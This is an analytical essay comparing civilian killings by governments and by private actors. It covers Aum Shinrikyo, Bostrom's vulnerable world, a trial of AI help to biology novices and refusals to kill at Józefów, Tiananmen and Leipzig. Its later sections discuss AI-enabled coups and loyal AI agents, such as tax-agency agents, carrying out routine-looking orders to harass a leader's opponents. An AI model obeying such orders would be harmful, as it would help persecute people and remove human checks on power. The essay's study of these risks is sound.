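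ACLED attributes 59 per cent of civilian deaths in 2025 to non-state armed groups and mobs. State forces carried out 35 per cent of that year's violent incidents against civilians, up from 20 per cent in 2020. Most of the gap between Uppsala's 92 per cent and ACLED's 59 per cent probably comes from El Fasher. If Uppsala's one-sided total had stayed at its 2024 level of 14,200, and governments had still killed 5,900 people, the non-state share would have been 58 per cent. The two projects define violence against civilians differently, so the close match with ACLED's figure is partly luck.

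### Who has killed more civilians since 1989

*Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (Our World in Data, 2024, updated October 2026) uses Uppsala's data to put deaths from one-sided violence between 1989 and 2025 at about 1.3 million. Non-state groups committed an estimated 310,000 of these killings. Eck and Hultman's average of 6,598 deaths a year gives about 172,000 for 1989 to 2014, and assuming the same average for the next ten years adds 66,000. Non-state killings in 2025 add about 71,000. Governments committed the remaining 990,000 or so.

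Rwanda accounts for most of the governments' total. UCDP's best estimate for the genocide is 759,800 deaths, though it notes much disagreement about the number.

| One-sided killings, 1989–2025 | Governments | Non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 990,000 | 310,000 |
| Without the Rwandan genocide | 230,000 | 310,000 |
| Without Rwanda or the killings of 2025 | 225,000 | 240,000 |

Over these 37 years, governments killed three times as many civilians as groups outside government if Rwanda is included, and fewer if it is not. The Rwandan genocide lasted a hundred days. The difference in the last row is too small to show which side killed more, because the total of 1.3 million is rounded and could be off by 50,000 in either direction.

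### Murder and terrorism

All of these killings together are far fewer than ordinary murders. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. That is nearly twice the number of people, including soldiers, who died in all organised violence in 2025. The two counts overlap a little, since a cartel killing in Mexico can appear in both the country's murder statistics and Uppsala's tables.

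Terrorists kill far fewer people. The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, counted 7,555 deaths in 2024 in its Global Terrorism Index. Other counts can be much higher. For 2019, the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database recorded more than 20,300 deaths, including 5,460 attackers, while the Australian index recorded 13,826.

Other differences come from definitions. Most researchers reserve the word terrorism for non-state violence meant to frighten or coerce a wider audience, but they disagree about attacks on soldiers and about attacks during civil wars, when the same insurgent group may bomb a market and fight the army. Uppsala's category of one-sided violence excludes killings of soldiers and killings by groups responsible for fewer than 25 civilian deaths in a year, but it includes massacres by an army-like force in a captured city, which many people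 would not call terrorism. Terrorism deaths cannot simply be added to Uppsala's total, because many victims would be counted twice.

The choice of source makes little difference to the comparison between terrorism and murder. The Maryland database records the most deaths in 2014, about 44,000. If every year since 1989 had been as bad, terrorists would have killed 1.6 million people, about a tenth of the number murdered.

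### The ratio of state to private killing

No one has a worldwide count of murders for most of the twentieth century, but a rough estimate is possible:

homicides = average world population × annual homicide rate × number of years

The world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900, 2.5 billion in 1950 and 5 billion in 1987, and averaged about 2.7 billion over those 88 years. A homicide rate of 7 to 10 per 100,000 people a year gives 17 to 24 million homicides over that period. The rate is the least certain figure, because few countries outside Europe and North America kept reliable records before 1950. It is based on the assumption that the world was somewhat more violent than it is today.

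For 1989 to 2025, an average population of 6.75 billion and a rate of 6 to 7 per 100,000 a year give 15 to 17.5 million homicides. This period is less than half as long as the first, but it has slightly more person-years, about 250 billion compared with 238 billion, because the population was so much larger.

The table adds killings of civilians by armed groups to the private total. For the earlier period, these are the roughly 4 million deaths that Rummel attributed to Mao's guerrillas, Chinese warlords and Yugoslav irregulars. The state totals here exclude those deaths.

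| | State killing (millions) | Private killing (millions) | State deaths per private death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1987, Rummel's total | 165 | 21–28 | 6–8 |
| 1900–1987, recount with famine | 106 | 21–28 | 4–5 |
| 1900–1987, recount of direct killing only | 63 | 21–28 | 2–3 |
| 1989–2025, one-sided violence | 1.0 | 15–18 | about 0.06 |

In the first period, governments killed more people than private actors did on every one of these totals. Murders would have matched even the narrowest state total only if the world's homicide rate had averaged about 25 per 100,000, more than four times the 2021 rate.

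The narrowest total still relies on Rummel's estimates for 216 smaller regimes and groups, which add up to 51 million deaths. If he overstated all of them eightfold, as he may have done for Tito's Yugoslavia, the state total would fall to about 23 million, roughly the number killed by private actors. That discount is surely too harsh for the whole list, since the Khmer Rouge killed more than a million people even on the low estimate and Japan's army killed millions of Chinese civilians. But it is easier to defend the claim that governments killed two or three times as many people as private actors than the claim that they killed seven or eight times as many.

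In the second period, private actors killed about 15 to 18 people for every civilian killed by a government in one-sided violence. Part of this gap comes from Uppsala's definition, which excludes prison deaths, famine deaths and civilians killed in bombardments. But even if governments were blamed for all 4.2 million conflict deaths since 1989, including soldiers and the victims of rebels, murderers would still have killed about four times as many people. Counting wartime deaths from hunger and disease would narrow the gap further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Sudan* puts the toll of that country's second civil war, from 1983 to 2005, at two million, far more than Uppsala's count of direct killings there. Even so, governments would have to be responsible for more than 10 million uncounted deaths to match the number killed by murderers.

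Homicide probably overtook killing by governments around 1980. During the Chinese famine of 1959–61, about 10 million people died each year, more than thirty times the number murdered worldwide. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge killed roughly 300,000 people a year on the low estimate, about as many as were murdered worldwide. No government since has killed on that scale year after year. Counting only direct killing, the only later year in which governments clearly killed more people than murderers did was 1994, when the government in Rwanda alone killed almost twice as many people as died by homicide worldwide.

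Murder is steady from year to year, while state killing comes in rare, very large bursts, so which kills more people depends on whether the period chosen includes one. The Nazis killed 11 to 12 million people, on a conservative count that includes Polish and Soviet civilians. Another mass killing on that scale would not bring government killings back above murders for the years since 1989, but a famine like China's would. Thirty-seven years without such a famine are not good evidence that one has become impossible, because China's was exceptional even in the first period.

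The murder total is also a poor guide to what individuals might do with AI. Most of the 458,000 homicides in 2021 had a single victim, and the killer usually needed no help planning it. Among private killers, terrorists who try to kill as many strangers as possible most resemble the people feared as potential misusers of AI. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attacks on record, killed about 3,000 people, which is about half the UN's minimum estimate of deaths over three days in El Fasher.

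## Aum Shinrikyo and the danger from individuals with better technology

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best historical test of what private people can do when they set out to kill very large numbers of strangers. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who expected the end of the world. Its two nerve gas attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 22 people.

### The sect and its attacks

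Shoko Asahara founded the group in the 1980s and taught that only his followers would survive a coming world war. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed several times as many in Russia. It ran businesses and received members' savings and property, and estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to about a billion. It also recruited science graduates. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses and genetic engineering at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, who made the nerve gas, had studied at the University of Tsukuba. Their laboratories were on a compound near Mount Fuji.

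The sect committed murder before it had any such weapons. In November 1989 members broke into the flat of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was preparing a lawsuit against it, and killed him, his wife and their 14-month-old son. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* links the sect's later turn to mass killing with its failure in elections. In 1990 its members sprayed a bacterial toxin from trucks near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. They had made it so crudely that it was harmless, and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of a smell, and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

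Nerve gas worked better. In June 1994 the sect released sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges in a case against it. Eight people died, the last of them in 2008, and more than 500 fell ill. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on three lines of the Tokyo underground during the morning rush hour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. The death toll is now 14, because a woman who had been bedridden since the attack died in 2020. The figure of 5,800 is too high for serious injuries. About 1,000 people had clear symptoms, and several thousand more went to hospital, many of them frightened rather than poisoned.

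Asahara gave the orders, and the followers who carried them out believed he was enlightened. Refusing was also dangerous, because the sect had already murdered members who tried to leave. The police ended the campaign by raiding the compound two days after the Tokyo attack and arresting Asahara in May. Japan hanged him and twelve others in 2018.

The police could have acted sooner. After the Matsumoto attack, they treated a local man as their main suspect, although the gas had left his wife in a coma. On New Year's Day 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound. The Tokyo attack came eleven weeks later, and one of its aims was to disrupt the police investigation.

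### Why the weapons killed so few

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state, but it is not known to have injured anyone. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied the sect's difficulties. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, they drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

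Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said at its launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a trained chemist could get much further by following a known procedure, which is why the study rated chemical weapons as more practical for terrorists. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, makes a similar point in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. He compares laboratory skill in biology to a trade that people learn through apprenticeship, and says that owning a recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé.

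Even the chemical attacks fell far short of what the sect wanted. Its members made the gas for Tokyo in a hurry because they expected a police raid. The result was impure, and they had only a crude way of spreading it. Secrecy probably hurt them too, because a secret group can't easily ask an outside expert what went wrong. An AI system without safeguards might give such a group that help.

Bleek concludes that Aum's failures did not deter the sect, so they are less reassuring than the death toll suggests. It spent about four years moving from one agent to another until something worked. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists as a "myth" the idea that the growth of amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* addresses the related argument that terrorists have always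 made do with simple methods. It points out that this does not prove they always will, because the know-how and equipment are spreading.

### Why an average can miss the largest attack

Terrorists carried out 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, according to *From pandemics to preparedness*, and few people died in any of them. The average death toll of those attacks would suggest a tiny danger.

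Averages of this kind work well for something like height. After measuring a thousand men, a researcher knows the average closely, and the next man through the door will not be ten times as tall as the rest. Deaths in wars and terrorist attacks behave differently because their distribution is heavy-tailed. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and meteorologist who collected data on wars in the early twentieth century, found that wars become rarer as they become deadlier, but only in proportion to a power of the number killed, as Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) explain in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*. If *x* is the number of deaths, the frequency of events of that size follows

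frequency of *x* ∝ 1 / *x*^α

where α sets how quickly large events become rare. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found the same pattern in terrorism since 1968. Small and large attacks fitted one curve, and models without a heavy tail would have badly underestimated future casualties.

The value of α determines whether the smaller or the larger events account for most of the deaths. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) puts it at about 2.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. At that value, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times as rare as attacks that kill at least 100. Because they are only ten times as deadly, the smaller attacks account for more of the deaths. For conventional wars, *Hypothetical Control of Fatal Quarrel Variability*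 gives an α of 1.8. Wars ten times as large are then only about six times as rare, so the largest wars account for most of the deaths. At that value the formula has no finite average, and the average of any real list of wars jumps whenever a war sets a new record. The Rwandan genocide caused such a jump in the average for one-sided killing by governments.

Clauset and Woodard tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They took 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 and removed the one in New York, which killed 2,749 people. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. They drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining data, fitted a curve to each, and calculated the chance of an attack as large as the one they had removed. When the curve was a power law, the chance for any single deadly attack was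 about 1 in 37,000. Over 13,274 attacks, that comes to about a 30 per cent chance of at least one.

Other curves that fitted the data about equally well gave different answers, and the full range was 11 to 35 per cent, which is wide but well above zero. Someone who looked at the whole curve would have thought an attack like 11 September quite possible, even though the average attack gave no reason to expect one.

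They also forecast the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021. It was 19 to 46 per cent if terrorists kept up the 2007 rate of about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4 to 12 per cent if the rate was 400 a year. No attack that large happened in those years, which is consistent with both forecasts and so doesn't confirm the method.

Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, found similar regularities in conflicts worldwide from 1989 to 2016 and in the records of individual terrorist organisations. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in their *Rejoinder*, called this regularity a puzzle because chance plays such a large part in any one attack.

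All of this assumes that the process producing the attacks stays roughly the same. Clauset and Woodard say this is unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes. The attacks in their data overwhelmingly involved guns, bombs and fire. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but terrorists have carried out so few that they hardly affect the estimate.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends the curve to attacks far larger than any that has happened, in a calculation it labels "naive". It assumes one biological or chemical attack a year, with attacks ten times as large being about three times as rare. The chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is then about 14 in a million. If deaths are capped at the present world population, the curve gives an average of about 180,000 deaths a year, nearly all of them from attacks of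 unprecedented size. I would not put much weight on this number, because the curve is fitted to casualties and so exaggerates deaths. The Tokyo attack, for example, is treated as an event with more than 1,000 casualties, but almost all of those people survived. The calculation does show how the expected toll can be in the hundreds of thousands even when past attacks have killed almost no one.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

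In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, and Bostrom thinks that was luck.

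His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

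- police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns,
- no authority can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and
- people's motives vary widely, so that a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Threats of punishment would not stop them, so the police would have to catch them before they act.

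He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He also argues that a government could not build the system in time once the danger was obvious, because it might have only hours or days of warning. It might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave it on standby.

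Bostrom stops short of recommending the Panopticon and does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He concedes that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a system on standby is a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of it. He says that surveillance of citizens would do little to stop governments from using a weapon they had reasons to use, and might make such dangers worse. He wants strong global governance to address those dangers. More modest steps include background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

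*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development may not continue. The first point is true but may not weaken Bostrom's argument, which needs only a few such people. Aum had at least a dozen with laboratories. The number of such people matters much more if destruction takes a large team, because then they have to find one another.

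The astronomer Milan Ćirković also thinks Bostrom looks for the remedy in the wrong place. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. He also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy the world, so a surveillance state might enlarge the group it was built to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum's members grew up in a democracy, but anyone weighing Bostrom's remedy still has to consider the possibility.

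The Aum case supports Bostrom's remedy less than it seems to. The sect owned land, employed chemists, had murdered a lawyer and had left traces of its work in the soil, so competent police with ordinary powers could probably have stopped the Tokyo attack. The Panopticon would make a real difference against someone who needs no compound or colleagues, but nobody of that kind has yet killed on this scale. Its danger is easier to foresee than its benefit, because a government that can intercept any citizen who starts to build a weapon can also intercept anyone who starts to organise a strike. That would remove most of the pressure that Rummel thought kept governments from killing.

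### How many dangerous individuals would match a government?

A simple formula makes the comparison between individuals and governments explicit:

deaths per year = capable people × yearly chance that each makes an attempt × chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose each person capable of such an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in a given year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills 100 million people. Each capable person then adds an average of 10 deaths a year. Rummel's total comes to about 1.9 million state killings a year, so about 190,000 capable people would cause the same average number of deaths.

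These inputs are invented, because nobody knows the chance that a skilled person will try to cause a pandemic, or how many people would die if one did. Small changes in them change the answer enormously.

| Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Capable people needed to match 1.9 million deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 billion | 1,900 |
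| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 100 million | 190,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 100 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 million | 19 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 190 million |

The figure for governments is also uncertain. The recount of direct killing gives 63 million deaths over 88 years, or about 720,000 a year. With the original inputs, 72,000 capable people would match that rate. Governments' one-sided killing since 1989 averages about 27,000 deaths a year, which 2,700 capable people would match.

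*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. With the original inputs, they would cause an average of 300,000 deaths a year, more than ten times the average for governments since 1989, but in a single catastrophe about every 330 years. The absence of such an attack so far is weak evidence about whether the inputs are right. If each of the 30,000 had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack each year, they would make an average of 0.3 attempts in ten years, so a decade without any would be the most likely result.

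To match Rummel's average, private groups would need to carry out about 136,000 attacks a year like the one in Tokyo, which killed 14 people. The case for fearing individuals more than governments therefore depends on how many people each successful attack kills, and so on weapons that spread by themselves, unlike sarin, which could never have killed millions in Aum's attacks.

The formula also keeps governments at their past average while giving individuals a new weapon, which biases the comparison against individuals. Governments ran the largest biological weapons programmes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts 15 countries that had one in the twentieth century, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. During the Second World War, the Japanese army's Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments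 and spread disease in China, where some estimates put the dead in the hundreds of thousands. Terrorists have never killed close to that many people with biological weapons.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater biological risk. In the model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps, and stronger actors are more likely to succeed at each. The paper finds that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

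An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and an amateur has a 30 per cent chance, with 10,000 amateurs for every state and everyone equally willing to try. If an attack takes ten steps, the state succeeds 35 per cent of the time and an amateur about once in 170,000 tries, so a successful attack is about six times as likely to come from the state. If it takes five steps, a successful attack is about 40 times as likely to come from an amateur. The danger from individuals therefore depends on how many of the steps AI can take over or make easy.

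### How much AI helps a novice

The largest published experiment on this question suggests that AI removed few of them in 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked alone, without human guidance, on five tasks that together simulate the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

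Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 69 per cent kept cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for finishing all three core tasks was only 1.32, so the gains did not multiply in this trial as they would across independent steps, where an advantage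 of 1.4 at each of ten steps would come to about 29.

The participants' experience fits this modest result. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often got details wrong in the task where details mattered most. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

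These results support Danzig's and Endy's emphasis on hands-on skill, at least for mid-2025 models, which are now more than a year old. A later model that got the details right might help more, especially if it could work out from a failed experiment what to change. Hong and colleagues tested beginners working alone for eight weeks. They did not test how much AI would help a team like Aum's, which had a trained virologist, its own laboratories and several years.

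## Józefów, Beijing and Leipzig: when people ordered to kill refused

Aum Shinrikyo needed about a dozen committed people for its attacks, but a government that kills on a large scale needs thousands, many of them ordinary conscripts or policemen, and some of them may refuse. How much a ruler would gain from AI that never refuses depends on how often people have refused and what difference it made.

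### Józefów, July 1942

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men from Hamburg, mostly middle-aged and working-class. On 13 July 1942 it surrounded the village of Józefów in occupied Poland. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he told the men that they were to shoot the village's Jews, including the women and children. He said the order came from the highest authorities. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

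According to *The Holocaust Chronicle*, about a dozen men accepted the offer to be excused, and the others killed 1,500 people. More dropped out as the shooting went on. In *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, Browning (2024) estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the battalion became killers. The killing in the area stopped only when hardly any Jews remained. By the end of 1943 the battalion and other police units had shot 38,000 Jews and helped deport 45,000 more to the extermination camp at Treblinka.

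The men who refused ran little risk. Browning points out that in 45 years of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a single case in which a German suffered severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. When the first man stepped forward and his captain grew angry, Trapp protected him. Trapp also excused Lieutenant Buchmann, who openly disapproved, from actions against Jews. For small shootings, officers asked for volunteers or picked men they knew were willing, and for large ones they did not force anyone to shoot. But almost everyone still had to guard the cordons and drive people from their homes. Even Buchmann once led his men to a killing, when Trapp was not there to protect him.

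### Two explanations of the same battalion

Browning rejects several explanations for why so many took part. Nobody had selected these men for the task, and most had reached adulthood before the Nazis took power. The police gave them ideological lessons, but the most thorough pamphlet on race came out in 1943, after most of their victims were dead.

Browning thinks conformity was the main reason the men took part. A man who refused to shoot left the killing to his comrades, and in a hostile country he had nobody else to turn to. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, not that killing was wrong, which spared them a quarrel with the rest.

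Browning also draws on the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who had a scientist instruct volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Two-thirds of the volunteers went to the highest level when they could hear the victim, who was an actor. Only 30 per cent did when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate that delivered the shock. Nearly everyone went along when they only had to help someone else give the shocks. When other participants, also actors, refused to continue, 90 per cent of the volunteers refused too.

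After Józefów, the policemen's commanders sent many later victims to Treblinka by train, and the men who loaded the trains felt almost no responsibility for what happened there. Railways and gas chambers were already reducing the number of people who had to kill someone they could see.

The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and disagreed. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, he argues that most Germans had long believed that Jews were a deadly danger, and that the killers therefore thought the slaughter was right. In his view, neither group pressure nor obedience explains their behaviour. One of his examples is a captain in the battalion who refused in writing to sign a pledge that his men would not steal, because he found it insulting. He was not afraid to disobey, yet he led his men in killing tens of thousands of people.

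*The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) presents the rival positions. Goldhagen noted that officers in at least nine police battalions had told their men they need not kill. Members of Battalion 101 hung photographs of their operations on a wall and ordered copies. His strongest example is a march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. An adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews. The guards went on to kill 275 of the 580 Jewish women, and none of the roughly 600 other prisoners who had set out.

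The march is hard to explain by obedience, but it does not show that most Germans would have done the same. Finkelstein, in *Daniel Jonah Goldhagen's Crazy Thesis*, attacked the idea that an enduring hatred of Jews explains the Holocaust. German doctors and nurses also murdered disabled patients, most of whom were German. Goldhagen says that the staff did not torture these patients, which suggests that hatred explains the cruelty better than the killing.

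How much a ruler would gain from obedient AI depends partly on whether Goldhagen or Browning is right. Goldhagen thinks the same Germans would have refused to kill the Danes or the people of Munich. If so, a ruler who wanted to kill people his soldiers did not hate would gain a great deal from AI. On Browning's account, pressure from a tight-knit unit is enough to make most men kill, so a ruler who already has such units would gain less.

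### Beijing, May and June 1989

In the spring of 1989 huge crowds of students and other citizens occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing to demand political reform. On 18 May the military leadership summoned Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, from a hospital where he was recovering from kidney stones. They told him to bring 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May.

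Xu refused to lead them, and a military court tried him for it in March 1990. The army's film of the trial stayed secret until a six-hour video appeared online in November 2025. The video is the best evidence of what he said, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives much of it in English. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March.

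At the briefing Xu asked what "other weapons" in the order meant, and an officer told him heavy machine guns. He answered that the protests were a mass political movement, which the leaders should settle by political means. If they had to use force, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that in a city, unlike on a battlefield, "good people and bad people are mixed together", and he feared a bloodbath. He added that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

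They insisted that he at least pass the order on, so he relayed it by telephone to the army's political commissar. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part. As a defendant, he had good reason to stress how little he had obstructed the order, but the prosecution's witnesses confirmed the call.

The government lost one general when Xu refused. Residents did more to delay the army by blocking its lorries on the roads into Beijing. On the night of 3 June the 38th Army fought its way in under another commander, and its soldiers fired on crowds along the western approach to Tiananmen Square. The government put the dead at about 300, including soldiers, while other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand. The army ended the protests by the next morning. A court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

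### Leipzig, October 1989

East Germans had been demonstrating in Leipzig on Mondays, after prayers in the city's churches. On 8 October 1989 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, ordered local party officials to prevent further "riots". The head of the Stasi, the secret police, told his staff to carry their pistols at all times. The BBC's *East Germany 1989* reports that many protesters feared a repeat of the Tiananmen crackdown, which Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, had praised.

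The next day, according to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, Stasi troops, soldiers and factory militia members. They planned to prevent a march from forming or, if that failed, to split it, surround the pieces and arrest the leaders. The police commanders had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came.

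At 18:35 the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister to agree that the police should act only in self-defence. The district's acting party chief then forbade action unless the crowd attacked, which it did not. He also telephoned Krenz to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station, but the marchers had passed it by the time Krenz called back. Nobody died. Honecker lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

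Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the security forces' will to act. The protesters' restraint also gave commanders no excuse to use force. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* mentions 30,000 leaflets in which local activists asked both sides to refrain from violence. Five militia companies also turned out with only 40 to 58 per cent of their men, and the rest of the men had stayed at home or joined the protest.

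In Hertle's account, no soldier in Leipzig refused an order to shoot, because no commander gave one. Revolution 89's *9 October in Leipzig* says that the forces withdrew without orders from Berlin to intervene. The leaders' own hesitation mattered, and they would still have had to decide whether to order force if their troops had been machines. But they might have chosen differently if they had known that every unit would arrive at full strength and obey.

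### Defection and the success of uprisings

Leipzig could be a lucky exception, so it helps to look at many uprisings. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. It reports that 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns tended to attract more people, and soldiers and police were more likely to defect as the crowds grew. Campaigns that won defections were much more likely to succeed.

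They counted large-scale breakdowns in the execution of orders. A refusal like Xu's would not count on its own, though half-empty militia companies might. The link between defection and success also exists partly because soldiers who think a government is about to fall have a good reason to abandon it.

Chenoweth and Evan Perkoski later found that mass killings occurred in nearly half of the uprisings since 1955, and little more than a third as often in nonviolent uprisings as in violent ones. This supports the idea that soldiers find it harder to shoot people who are not shooting at them, although governments that face nonviolent movements may also be less brutal to begin with. But the protection has been weakening. Chenoweth found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the decade after 2010, well before any army could replace its soldiers with AI.

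### The argument that AI ends the need for cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that if AI systems loyal to one person could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and other workers, that person could seize power without first winning over supporters. Strikes would have little effect afterwards, and the new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped. The paper adds that AI systems would not have to make up the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

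All this assumes AI far more capable than today's, including robots that fully replace human soldiers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who writes the blog Windows on Theory, thinks the danger could arrive sooner, because a loyal AI bureaucracy could do great harm without any robots. He compares this with East Germany, where 1 per cent of the population, about 160,000 people, informed for the Stasi in addition to its full-time staff. Stasi officers had to recruit and manage these informants, any of whom could lie or lose their nerve. Loyal AI agents that read messages and financial records would do neither.

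Barak gives the example of a leader who uses a tax agency run by AI agents to harass opponents. Each agent receives an order to investigate one taxpayer. The order looks routine, so even an agent with good values might comply. A human inspector who went home and read the newspaper might notice that the people under investigation all belonged to the opposition.

The Stasi's record also counts against part of his argument. The authorities in Leipzig knew in advance that a very large crowd was coming, but they lacked enough reliable people to act on that knowledge. An automated Stasi would have given Honecker better information but no more policemen. It might have helped him earlier, by identifying the organisers of the first small protests while a few arrests could still have stopped them.

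### How much protection would be lost

If people usually obey, a ruler might gain little by replacing them with machines. Suppose a commander needs a certain number of killers and some share of the men will refuse. The number of men he must bring is

men needed = killers needed ÷ (1 − share who refuse)

If a fifth of the men refuse, as may have happened in Battalion 101, a massacre that takes 500 killers requires 625 men. If half refuse, it requires 1,000. A modern state can easily find the extra men, which suggests that open refusal has rarely saved the victims of a determined government.

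A shortage of men limited the German police more than conscience did. Goldhagen cites an estimate from November 1941 that the uniformed police, who had fewer than 300,000 men, needed almost 100,000 more. Obedient AI would therefore help a government like Hitler's mainly by adding manpower.

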